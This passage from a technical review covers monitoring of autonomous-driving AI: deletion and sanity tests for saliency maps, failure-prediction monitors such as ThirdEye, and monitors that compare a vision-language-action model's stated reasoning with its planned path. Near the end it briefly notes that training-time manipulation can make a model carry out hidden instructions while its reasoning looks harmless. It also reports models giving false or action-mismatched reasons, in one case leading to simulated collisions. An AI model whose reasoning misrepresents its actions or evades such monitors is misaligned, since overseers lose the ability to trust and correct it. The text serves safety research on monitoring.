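Other methods compute a map directly from the network's internal activity. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) uses attention values, the weights a transformer network uses to combine parts of its input, and reports that this is more efficient than using gradients. However, *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) warns that attention does not necessarily match the evidence behind a decision, especially in planners with several components.

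### The deletion test step by step

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so engineers have to test a map indirectly. If the marked pixels drove the output, removing them should change it quickly. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image and record the output.
2. Rank the pixels by their value in the map, highest first.
3. Remove the first few per cent, for example by turning them black, and run the network again.
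4. Repeat until a set share of the image is gone.
5. Plot the output against the share removed and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area means that the output fell quickly, which is evidence that the map is faithful. Suppose a detector responds to a pedestrian with 0.9, and the image has four tiles. One map ranks the pedestrian's tile first. The response falls to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 as the tiles are removed, and the area is 0.21. Another map ranks the sky first. Its responses are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the area is 0.59.

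The model's output eventually falls whatever order the pixels are removed in, so the area under the curve needs a baseline. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) repeats the test with the pixels in random order to get the score an uninformative map would receive. It also runs an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

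If a controller outputs a path instead of a probability, engineers can measure the average distance between the new path and the original one as they delete pixels. This distance should grow quickly if the map is faithful. They should first check how far the path moves when the whole image is missing, because deleting pixels will barely move the path if the model relies largely on the car's motion history, however good the map is. The *CausalDriveBench* results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 may be such a model.

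How pixels are removed also matters, because a network that has never received images with black patches may respond to the patches themselves rather than to the missing information. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) mention noise and interpolation as alternatives. They also write ten measures of faithfulness, including deletion and insertion, in a common notation, and point out that different measures often give conflicting results for the same maps.

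### Maps that barely change when the network does

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that some maps failed a much simpler test. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a useful map must change when an experimenter replaces them with random numbers. In the example above, new weights of 0.5 and 2 would change the map from (3, 0.1) to (0.5, 2). Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of deep networks one after another and compared the new map with the original after each step.

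Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, did badly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the method's maps became noisier but kept clear edges even after all the network's weights were randomised. The method was acting largely as an edge detector. Its maps look convincing because people expect an object's outline to be important.

In another test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, although the network recognised digits no better than chance. Only two methods fully passed the checks. The paper also notes that, for some methods, two maps looked very similar but differed on a numerical measure.

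*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the checks to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its own transformer changed greatly when the weights did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the checks by showing that their results depend on the task and the images. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both marked the correct object and passed. A poor result in the original test may therefore come partly from the images.

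The textbook calls passing the check a bare minimum for every explanation method. Engineers have to run it before release, since they cannot randomise the weights of a controller that is driving. The check also exposes a problem with one fast type of map. Guo and colleagues train a separate network that produces a map in a single run without accessing the model it explains. This method might be fast enough for a car, but if a flipped bit or a software update changed the controller, the map for a given image would stay the same.

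### Why strong detections seem to have worse explanations

Florez-Zela examined whether deletion scores remain comparable when the driving domain changes. The study used one fixed pedestrian detector and 300 detected pedestrians from each of two sets of video recorded from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. For each pedestrian, Florez-Zela cropped the image to about three times the person's width and height, made D-RISE maps with 2,000 masks and ran a deletion test in 25 steps. The test measured a response that combined the detector's confidence with how well its new box overlapped the original one. The detection strength is the value of this response before any deletion.

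| Dataset | Detector's confidence | Detection strength | Area under the deletion curve | Area divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

A larger area indicates a less faithful map. The way the test works explains most of why the detector's most confident detections seem to have the worst explanations. If one response falls in a straight line from 0.8 to zero and another from 0.4 to zero, the first area is twice as large, even though both maps are equally good at finding what matters. The rank correlation between strength and area was 0.82 for JAAD, 0.70 for PIE and 0.76 overall. Dividing by strength removes most of the rise, as shown in the last column, which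 is a rough calculation from the averages. Florez-Zela used a similar correction only as a secondary check, because it becomes unstable when the response is weak.

A monitor that did not account for this effect would wrongly rate the maps of weak detections as the most faithful. This error is dangerous because weak detections matter most for safety.

Florez-Zela then compared only pedestrians with similar detection strength. Between strengths of 0.2 and 0.8, the areas for PIE were still larger than those for JAAD by 0.034 to 0.048, and these differences were statistically significant. At the two extremes, where the samples were mostly smaller, there was no clear difference. So the same detector and explanation method gave less faithful maps for PIE than for JAAD. The cause is unknown, but lighting, partial occlusion and the size of pedestrians in the image could all contribute. Engineers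 who set a threshold for deletion scores in one city therefore have to check it again before using it in another.

The study also tested EigenCAM, which needs only one run of the detector and does not target a particular pedestrian. Its average area was 0.350, compared with 0.112 for D-RISE, so EigenCAM was much less faithful by this measure. As with D-RISE, its scores rose with detection strength, which suggests that the effect comes from the deletion test rather than from D-RISE.

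These results come from a single detector. They cover only pedestrians the detector found, because a missed pedestrian leaves no detection to explain. The paper is also inconsistent about the largest share of the image removed, which is 50 per cent in its text but 30 per cent in its table of settings.

### Predicting failures from unusual maps

A saliency map can be a useful warning signal even if nobody has shown that it is faithful. If maps change in a recognisable way before a failure, a monitor can respond to the change without interpreting it. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second model to predict a steering network's error from its saliency maps. This method requires a record of past errors, whereas Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, set their alarm threshold using only normal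 driving.

ThirdEye makes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies of each camera image and reduces the map to a single score. The team tried three scores: the average value of the map, the average change since the previous map, and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps. ThirdEye then takes the highest or the mean score in a window of about one second and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. As in SelfOracle, the threshold is set so that 5 per cent of normal windows should exceed it.

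The published formula for the second score is flawed because it adds signed changes, so increases and decreases can cancel out. If the marked area moved from the road to the sky while the total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The team's code may differ from the formula, since the distribution they fitted allows only positive scores.

The team tested ThirdEye on 349 simulated failures of a steering network. About a third occurred in darkness, rain, snow or fog. The others occurred in sunshine, with versions of the network that had been made faulty on purpose, for example by training them on wrongly labelled data. These sunshine failures are a good test of the idea because an input monitor may detect nothing unusual in the images until the car is leaving the road.

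Using the second score and the highest value in each window, ThirdEye detected 99 per cent of all failures up to three seconds ahead, with a precision of 44 per cent. SelfOracle detected 86 per cent, with a precision of 31 per cent. For the faulty networks alone, ThirdEye detected 100 per cent of failures and SelfOracle 74 per cent. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in one-second windows would produce about 180 false alarms per hour of normal driving.

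Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, repeated the comparison on 265 failures and added ensembles of steering networks. They gave each monitor the threshold that suited it best. Two of the three researchers had also worked on ThirdEye. The table shows the share of failures detected, with precision in brackets.

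| Monitor | Bad weather with changed light | Bad weather only | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 94% (19%) | 75% (12%) | 95% (43%) | 88% (24%) |
| SelfOracle | 95% (72%) | 84% (44%) | 57% (65%) | 79% (60%) |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% (42%) | 89% (91%) | 92% (100%) | 94% (78%) |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% (100%) | 90% (91%) | 93% (98%) | 94% (96%) |

ThirdEye again detected far more of the faulty networks' failures than SelfOracle did, but it did worse in bad weather, mainly because of its many false alarms. The ensembles did better than both on average. But they consisted of newly trained networks and apparently scored images recorded while a faulty network was driving, so they may have detected the car's unusual position on the road rather than the fault itself.

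ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, so ThirdEye must have taken at least a quarter of a second on the same processor, which is too slow to check ten images a second.

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* extends the idea to end-to-end planners with several cameras. It searches the images for the regions that matter most to the planned path and derives three statistics from the resulting map as possible signs of risk. The paper criticises ThirdEye for relying on attention, but ThirdEye's "attention maps" are gradient maps, so the objection does not apply as stated.

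A monitor based on saliency maps should also do better than one that does not use the network's internal signals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compares monitors with and without such signals for VAD, an end-to-end planner. A monitor that used internal signals scored 0.868 at distinguishing large planning errors from small ones, where 0.5 is chance. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal signals brought no clear improvement. The paper did not test saliency maps, but neither ThirdEye study includes such a simple baseline.

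### A monitor with three checks

For a car that plans ten times a second, these results favour a slow audit of the saliency maps alongside faster monitors. The audit could sample one image a minute and process it on a separate computer.

A runtime monitor would first test a saliency map's stability by adding slight noise to the image and making the map again. If the controller's path stays the same but the ranking of the marked regions changes a lot, the map is too fragile to use. If the path changes as well, the controller may be unstable. A saliency method that only outlines edges would pass this test easily, so the test is not enough by itself.

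The audit would then run a deletion test, removing regions once in the map's order of importance and once in random order. If the path moves no faster in the map's order than in random order, the map is uninformative. To avoid the effect that Florez-Zela found, the monitor should compare scores only between images for which removing every region moves the path by a similar distance.

Finally, the audit would compare the map with typical maps, for instance by recording how much of the marked area lies on the road and on other vehicles. The reference values should come from the same manoeuvre and operating domain, because a left turn at night normally produces a different map from a straight road at noon.

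Computing time depends mainly on how many times the network has to run. The figures in the table are based on NVIDIA's reported 99 milliseconds per plan and the assumption that calculating a gradient takes about as long as three ordinary runs.

| Step | Equivalent runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One simple gradient map | 3 | 0.3 s |
| One SmoothGrad map from 20 copies | 60 | 5.9 s |
| Deletion test with 25 steps, in both orders | 50 | 5.0 s |
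| One D-RISE map from 2,000 masks | 2,000 | 198 s |

The audit takes about 5.6 seconds with two simple gradient maps, the deletion test and one run without the image. Auditing one image a minute uses 9 per cent of the second computer's time, while the controller's own computer has almost no time to spare. Every run has to use the same random numbers, as in VLA-FAIL. D-RISE is too slow here, as a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.75 kilometres before the map was ready. Florez-Zela likewise recommends D-RISE for offline or periodic audits.

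The audit's result arrives seconds later, too late to prevent a crash, but it can reveal that the maps have become unreliable, for example in a new city. Engineers should then stop using the maps in accident reports or as input to a monitor like ThirdEye, but the car does not need to brake.

### Why a map that passes can still mislead

A deletion test can pass a wrong explanation. Deleting a pedestrian on a zebra crossing also deletes some of the stripes around them, so the braking command may weaken quickly whether the network was responding to the person or to the stripes. Deleting smaller regions separates the two better but takes more runs.

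A correct map can also fail the test. Suppose two traffic lights show red and the network brakes if it detects either. Removing one light doesn't change the output, so the curve stays flat at first even though the map correctly marks both.

A saliency map shows only where the relevant pixels are. It can mark a traffic light correctly while the network misclassifies red as green, an error that an explanation in words would be more likely to reveal. A map can also be faithful to a bad decision. If a network steers by the kerb because all its training roads had one, a faithful map will mark the kerb and pass all three checks until the car reaches a road without a kerb.

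When a saliency map looks wrong, either the driving or the map may be at fault. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes a driving network with built-in attention maps and shows scenes in which the maps miss the correct cause. One example is right turns, where a driver should look both ways first. The paper leaves open the possibility that the attention model simply failed to explain the situation.

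## Checking stated reasoning against what the vehicle does

A stated reason, such as stopping because the light is red, names a conclusion, which a saliency map does not. But the reason may be false, the planned path may not follow it, or something else may have caused the path. While the car is driving, a monitor can compare the reason with the scene and the path. To find out what caused the path, engineers have to replace the text and generate the path again, which they normally do before release.

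### Is the reason true of the scene?

Yu and colleagues judged the 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 using the camera video and the car's position, but not the planned path. A third of the reasons (50) were unreliable. Of these, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were illogical. Six reasons had two of these faults.

The model's stated reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The model can easily see a vehicle directly ahead, but for a lane change it has to infer where the lanes lead and whether a gap is free.

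*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower claims in CARLA, a driving simulator where the correct answers are known. When Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a traffic light, it named the right colour in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the light's distance and colour. ORION, another vision-language-action model, called a nearby red light green almost half the time, although its training data came from CARLA.

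A stated reason can also be true but omit something important. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane more than 10 metres ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning mentioned the pedestrian in only about 76 per cent of cases. A monitor that checks only the claims in the text would miss these omissions.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasons depend on the images at all. They digitally erased the object that the model had named in its reason, including its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons never treated the erased object as still present. This is encouraging, but the experiment covers only objects that were really there, so it does not show how often a model invents an object.

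To check a stated reason while the vehicle is driving, a monitor needs its own description of the scene. A large general model cannot yet supply one reliably. For *CausalDriveBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used camera images, a map and the positions of other road users to describe what was influencing the car. Human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the 3,189 scene descriptions, mostly because the model had misjudged whether an object mattered.

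Asking the driving model to check itself looks even less promising. On the benchmark's cause-and-effect questions, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 37 per cent, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same language backbone, scored 71 per cent. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

### Comparing a sentence with a list of waypoints

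The stated reasoning is in words, which might be "nudge left", while the path is a list of 64 positions in metres. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to compare the two.

The rule-based monitor translates the text and the path into a fixed set of labels. It labels the text using a dictionary of 200 phrases, and the path using speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every stated manoeuvre appears in the path in the right order. This is fast, but the dictionary cannot cover every way of describing a manoeuvre.

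The ego-frame monitor gives the text to a judge, usually a language model, together with the car's planned position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. The planned positions are relative to the car's position and heading when it makes the plan. The judge scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm.

The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same data and adds the car's position in its lane. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and calculates how far each waypoint lies from the centre of each route. It then picks the route with the smallest sum of squared distances:

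*E* = *e*₀² + *e*₁² + … + *e*₆₄²

Here *e*₀ is the distance at the car's current position, and the others are the distances at the 64 waypoints. The judge receives the signed distances from the chosen route, so it can detect whether the car stays near the centre, drifts or changes lanes.

Picking the best-fitting route could hide a wrong turn. If the action in the text is to go straight on but the path follows the right-turn lane perfectly, all the distances are close to zero. The monitor therefore also gives the judge the heading change of both the path and the route, which should reveal the turn.

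### A trash bin on a bend

In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's output included the stated reason that the car was nudging left because a trash bin was sticking out into the lane. The road was bending to the right, so although the planned path ended well to the right of the car's initial heading, it did not necessarily contradict the stated reason.

| Measured from | Start of the path | After 6.4 seconds | Apparent movement |
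|---|---|---|---|
| The car's initial heading | 0 m | 6.58 m to the right | 6.58 m to the right |
| The centre of the lane | 0.96 m to the right | 0.54 m to the left | 1.50 m to the left |

The lane shifted about 8.1 metres to the right but the car moved only 6.6 metres, so the car ended up 1.5 metres further left in its lane, matching its stated nudge to the left. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the ego-frame monitor flagged the stated reasoning and the motion as inconsistent, while the lane-aware monitor accepted them.

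Bends in the road caused many such errors. Across the four judges, lane data removed false positives on 21 different pairs. In 16 of these, the two measures of sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Lane data also revealed a few paths that matched the text only when measured from the car's heading.

The same problem affects a result from Manalu and colleagues. In 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5 had generated text announcing a move to the left or right, they checked on which side the path ended. The sides agreed in 71 scenes, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The team describes no correction for the shape of the road, so the trash-bin path would count as a contradiction. Checking the endpoint would also misjudge a car that steers around an obstacle and returns to its line.

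Bends probably do not explain the whole result. They should scatter the endpoints in both directions and still leave the typical left-hand path further left than the typical right-hand one, but the medians differed by only 0.01 metres. Unreliable reasons may have contributed, since they are common for lane changes and the team did not filter them out.

### How accurate and how fast the monitors were

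Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable reasons. Human annotators found that the path did not carry out the reason in 26 of them. The F1 score in the table combines missed mismatches and false positives. If a monitor catches *D* mismatches, misses *M* and wrongly flags *F* pairs, the score is 2*D* / (2*D* + *M* + *F*), and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught, of 26 | Matching pairs flagged, of 74 | F1 | Typical time per check |
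|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 27.2 s |
| Ego-frame | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 2.9 s |
| Ego-frame | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.09 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.8 s |
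| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Adding lane data helped more than using a stronger model as the judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model running on a single graphics processor, scored higher with lane data than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. However, the lane-aware monitor depends on an accurate map and position. The simulator supplied the map, but on a real road the map may be out of date, for example at roadworks.

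The rule-based monitor may have done badly partly because the controller's training had already removed many of the mismatches that such rules can detect. NVIDIA rewarded the Alpamayo models for agreement between text and path, and the monitor uses a set of manoeuvres from that training.

Some of the judges' remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. For example, Qwen3.5-4B rejected a stop because the car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second. Other errors, such as the false alarm on a car that was keeping its distance, came from missing data on the gaps between vehicles.

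Slow checking is a serious obstacle. In the 3.75 seconds that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs for a lane-aware check, a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres and the controller produces about 37 new plans. With Qwen3.5-4B, the car would travel 424 metres before the check finished. Both models spend most of this time generating text before they answer. Jev 1.14 generates no text and almost keeps up with ten plans a second, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. These times exclude preparing the lane data. The team also ran Jev over an internet connection, which a car could not rely on.

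A monitor may not have to check every plan, because successive plans overlap. It can also wait for a mismatch to persist. In a test on 92 pairs, 25 of them mismatched, Yu and colleagues required two flags in a row from the lane-aware monitor with Qwen3.5-4B. This cut false positives from 16 to 2, but the monitor caught only 15 mismatches instead of 22.

### From a mismatch to an unsafe path

A path can depart from its stated reason and still be safe. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe (27 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3 per cent). If mismatches and danger were unrelated, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in a thousand samples of this size.

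The table shows how well each monitor worked as a safety alarm. The last column comes from a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, which the team picked from hazardous or unusual scenes.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths caught, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe paths | Unsafe paths caught in hazardous scenes, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 7 |
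| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |
| Rule-based | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |

All four lane-aware versions caught the same seven unsafe paths, the ones that departed from the stated manoeuvre. The ego-frame monitor caught five or six and raised 28 to 44 false alarms. In the hazardous scenes it caught seven to nine, about as many as the lane-aware monitor, so the advantage of lane data is less certain there.

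Of the best version's 18 false alarms, 14 were for paths that did depart from the stated reason but were safe anyway. Even a perfect consistency monitor would raise 19 false alarms, and only 27 per cent of its alarms would concern an unsafe path. A better judge therefore cannot solve this problem. The monitor would also need to assess whether a mismatch is dangerous, for example by checking the distance to other road users.

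SelfOracle did much worse, even though it had an advantage in the simulator. The simulator rebuilds its images from recorded drives, so they contain visual errors when the car leaves the recorded route. These errors raise SelfOracle's score but would not occur on a real road. Yu and colleagues regard their comparison monitors as simple reference points, so the results do not show that checking the stated reason works better than the best available safety monitors.

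The team tested all the monitors on recordings. No alarm changed how the car drove, so nobody yet knows whether acting on these alarms would prevent accidents.

### People selected the reliable reasons

Another important limit of these results is that the monitors received only pairs whose reasons human annotators had already judged reliable, and a monitor in a moving car has no annotator to do this.

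An unreliable reason can make the comparison misleading in both directions. If the path follows a dangerous reason, such as the one for overtaking towards an oncoming car, the monitor raises no alarm. If the path instead keeps the vehicle in its lane, the monitor raises an alarm because the path and the reason disagree, even though the path is the better of the two.

The lane-aware monitor caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths with reliable reasons, but the team did not test it on the 8 with unreliable reasons. Its detection rate for all 17 could therefore be from 41 to 88 per cent. Its number of false alarms is also unknown.

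A filter that discards the types of reasons that are often wrong, such as those for lane changes, would switch off the check for some of the riskiest manoeuvres. A better filter would have to compare each claim with the scene, which even people find difficult in unusual situations. In the hazardous scenes, two annotators initially agreed on whether a reason was reliable in only 13 of 19 cases.

### When sensor noise changes the stated reason

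*Lost in Fog* describes a way to use the stated reasoning without first deciding whether it is true. If slightly disturbing the image changes the reasoning, the path may have become unreliable too. The study ran Alpamayo-R1 on clean images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes and on eight degraded versions of each, with noise, fog or changed brightness, which gave 15,968 comparisons. The reasoning counted as changed if even one word differed, which happened in 34 per cent of comparisons.

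The path shifted by 4.1 metres on average when the text stayed the same and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when the text changed. The study calculates this shift by squaring the distance each of the 64 waypoints moves, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so a path on which every waypoint moves by 1 metre has a shift of 8 metres. The averages therefore correspond to about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per waypoint. The study counts a path as unsafe if its shift exceeds 5 metres, which is only about 0.6 metres per waypoint. That could matter next to a cyclist but might be harmless on an empty road.

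More severe noise could have changed both the text and the path, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The table separates the eight conditions to test this possibility.

| Degradation | Reasons changed | Path shift, changed reason compared with unchanged | Large shifts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 17% | 13.5 times | 77% | 4% |
| Noise, level 10 | 18% | 12.8 times | 79% | 4% |
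| Brighter image | 32% | 7.5 times | 73% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 34% | 4.5 times | 60% | 10% |
| Noise, level 30 | 35% | 4.6 times | 60% | 11% |
| Darker image | 39% | 4.1 times | 64% | 13% |
| Noise, level 50 | 45% | 3.2 times | 62% | 19% |
| Noise, level 70 | 53% | 2.7 times | 63% | 27% |

Noise severity explains part of the link, because stronger noise changed more reasons and also moved the paths further. It cannot explain all of it, since in every condition the path shifted more when the reason changed than when it didn't. The scene may also play a role. If the model is close to switching between following a car and changing lanes, a little noise can change both the text and the path.

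Random numbers could also produce the link. Alpamayo-R1 chooses its words partly at random, and its decoder turns random noise into a path. The team reset the random numbers before each run but does not report resetting them again between the text and the path. If a changed reason is one word longer, the decoder may start from different noise and produce a different path, regardless of the text's meaning. At the heaviest noise level, paths with changed reasons shifted by about 23 metres, close to the average of 21.8 for all conditions. A shift that hardly varies with severity is consistent with either a new decision or new random numbers. Generating several paths from the same clean image and the same text would show how much randomness contributes.

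The bigger obstacle for a runtime monitor is the missing clean image. The study suggests several substitutes but has tested none of them.

The monitor could compare each reason with the one given for the previous image. This might detect sudden glare, but steady fog degrades both images, so the text may not change. The monitor would also raise an alarm when the text changes because the scene has changed. Nguyen and colleagues observed that Alpamayo's reasons sometimes switch between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and turning right, from one step to the next. These switches would trigger further alarms.

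The monitor could add slight noise to a copy of the current image and run the model again. If the stated reason changes, the decision is fragile. Each check needs at least one extra run, and the current image may already be degraded before the noise is added.

Engineers could use the study's pairs to train a small model that estimates the path shift from the text alone. The model would not need a second image, but it might fail on kinds of degradation missing from its training data.

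### Replacing the reason to see whether the path follows

When experimenters replace the text, they keep the images, the car's motion history and the random numbers the same. Nguyen and colleagues first reinserted each model's own text and got nearly the same path, which shows that the replacement procedure itself does not disturb the result.

When researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 false reasons on an empty road, its planned path responded to the meaning of the text. A reason to stop for a stationary car shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a reason to stop for a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. A reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

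The effect on a single plan was weak, since 0.39 metres in two seconds corresponds to braking at 0.2 m/s². But the effect accumulated when the team inserted the same reason into every plan. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than it did with its own reasons.

ORION's planned path also changed when the text changed, but it did not follow the text's meaning. A reason to stop for a pedestrian lengthened the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds by 0.19 metres. A text that ORION had produced before braking shortened it by 0.43 metres, but the same words in random order shortened it by almost as much (0.42 metres). Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.82 metres.

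The team also placed real obstacles in the simulation and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false reason, that the road was clear. The car always stopped when the model used its own reasons. With the false reason, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car every time, so the false reason overrode the camera images only when the obstacle was small.

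Manalu and colleagues used real driving recordings to measure how far each edit to the text moved the path. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase to separate the effect of the text's meaning from that of its wording. The table gives the result as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking all the cameras.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted |
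|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
| ORION | −1% | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Deleting its text changed the planned path no more than paraphrasing it did. The model can apparently plan a path without the text, but wrong text can still shift the path. For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text mattered more than its content.

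*CausalDriveBench* found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path practically unchanged, but it tested this in only one scene. Its broader claim that language and action are decoupled rests on a comparison of 13 models, in which accuracy on causal questions was unrelated to error in the planned path. This comparison shows that a model can be good at one task and bad at the other, but it does not test whether a model's own stated reason influences its path.

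### Do the three studies conflict?

The headline results for Alpamayo 1.5 sound incompatible, but the experiments differ in their scenes and their yardsticks.

| Study | Scenes | Yardstick | Effect of changing the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated roads, unfamiliar to the model | Normal variation in the results | Strong |
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 real events in the model's usual format | Effect of blanking the cameras | Weak, at 14 to 19% |
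| *CausalDriveBench* | One real scene from another dataset | Change in the path | Practically none |

Nguyen and colleagues call the effect strong because it is large compared with the variation in their results, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak because it is small compared with the effect of losing all camera images. Both descriptions can be true. The two teams agree that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 does, and that ORION hardly responds to it.

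The absolute sizes of the effects are not far apart either. If the slight braking in the simulator continued at the same rate for 6.4 seconds, the end of the path would move by about 4 metres. In the real recordings, rewriting the decision moved it by 2.1 metres. The comparison is rough because the edits and roads were different. The simulator should also give the larger effect, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. Its images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo 1.5, which probably weakens their influence and strengthens that of the text.

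The single scene in *CausalDriveBench* could be one where the images dominate, like the simulated road with a stationary car. But if text gains influence when the images are weak, it should have moved the path when the experimenters hid the images, and it did not as long as the model still had the car's motion history. Repeating the test on many scenes, with the images faded out step by step, could resolve this disagreement. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that the stated reason has some influence on Alpamayo 1.5's path, but usually much less than the camera images.

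The causal results for Alpamayo-R1 also help to interpret *Lost in Fog*. Rewriting the model's stated decision moved its path by an average of about 0.5 metres more than a paraphrase did, and the other changes of meaning moved it by 0.1 metres or less. *Lost in Fog* found a much larger shift, about 2.7 metres per waypoint, when the stated reason changed. The studies measure the shift differently, but the text alone probably did not cause most of it. It more likely came from something that affected both the reason and the path, such as a misread image, or from the random numbers.

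### Why a consistency check can work without causation

A consistency check can work even if the stated reason does not cause the planned path, provided both depend on the scene. Similarly, an aircraft's computer can compare a measured airspeed with one calculated from lift, although neither causes the other. If the two airspeeds disagree, at least one is wrong.

Suppose the text and the path each give the wrong manoeuvre in 5 of 100 scenes. If these errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25 of 100 scenes, so a perfect comparison catches 95 per cent of the path errors, but half of its alarms are due to errors in the text. If the path always follows the text, both are wrong in the same five scenes and the comparison catches none of the errors. Real controllers fall between these cases because the text and the path depend on the same cameras.

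This check is therefore at a disadvantage when the text strongly influences the path. Yu and colleagues point to a related security benefit, citing research by Severi and colleagues on language models that an attacker has manipulated during training. Such a model can carry out a hidden instruction while its reasoning looks harmless. Comparing the reasoning with what the model does might reveal the manipulation, even though reading the reasoning alone would not.

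High agreement is not evidence of causation either. In most of their scenarios, Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's text and speed agreed more often than Alpamayo 1.5's, although the meaning of ORION's text had no sensible effect on its path. ORION apparently derived both its text and its speed from the images. With a stationary car 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's text and speed agreed only 13 per cent of the time, because it had braked early and was already crawling while its text still said to slow down. A monitor that compared only the current speed change with the text would constantly raise false alarms about safe driving here.

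What engineers should do with the result depends on how much the text influences the path. If it has little influence, an accident report should not present it as the cause of a manoeuvre, and correcting a false reason will not correct the path. If it has a strong influence, a false claim that the road is clear can lead to a collision, as in the simulated tests with pedestrians. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting such false claims before the text reaches the part of the model that generates the path. The monitor would have to check the reason against the scene quickly enough to finish before each plan.

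## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

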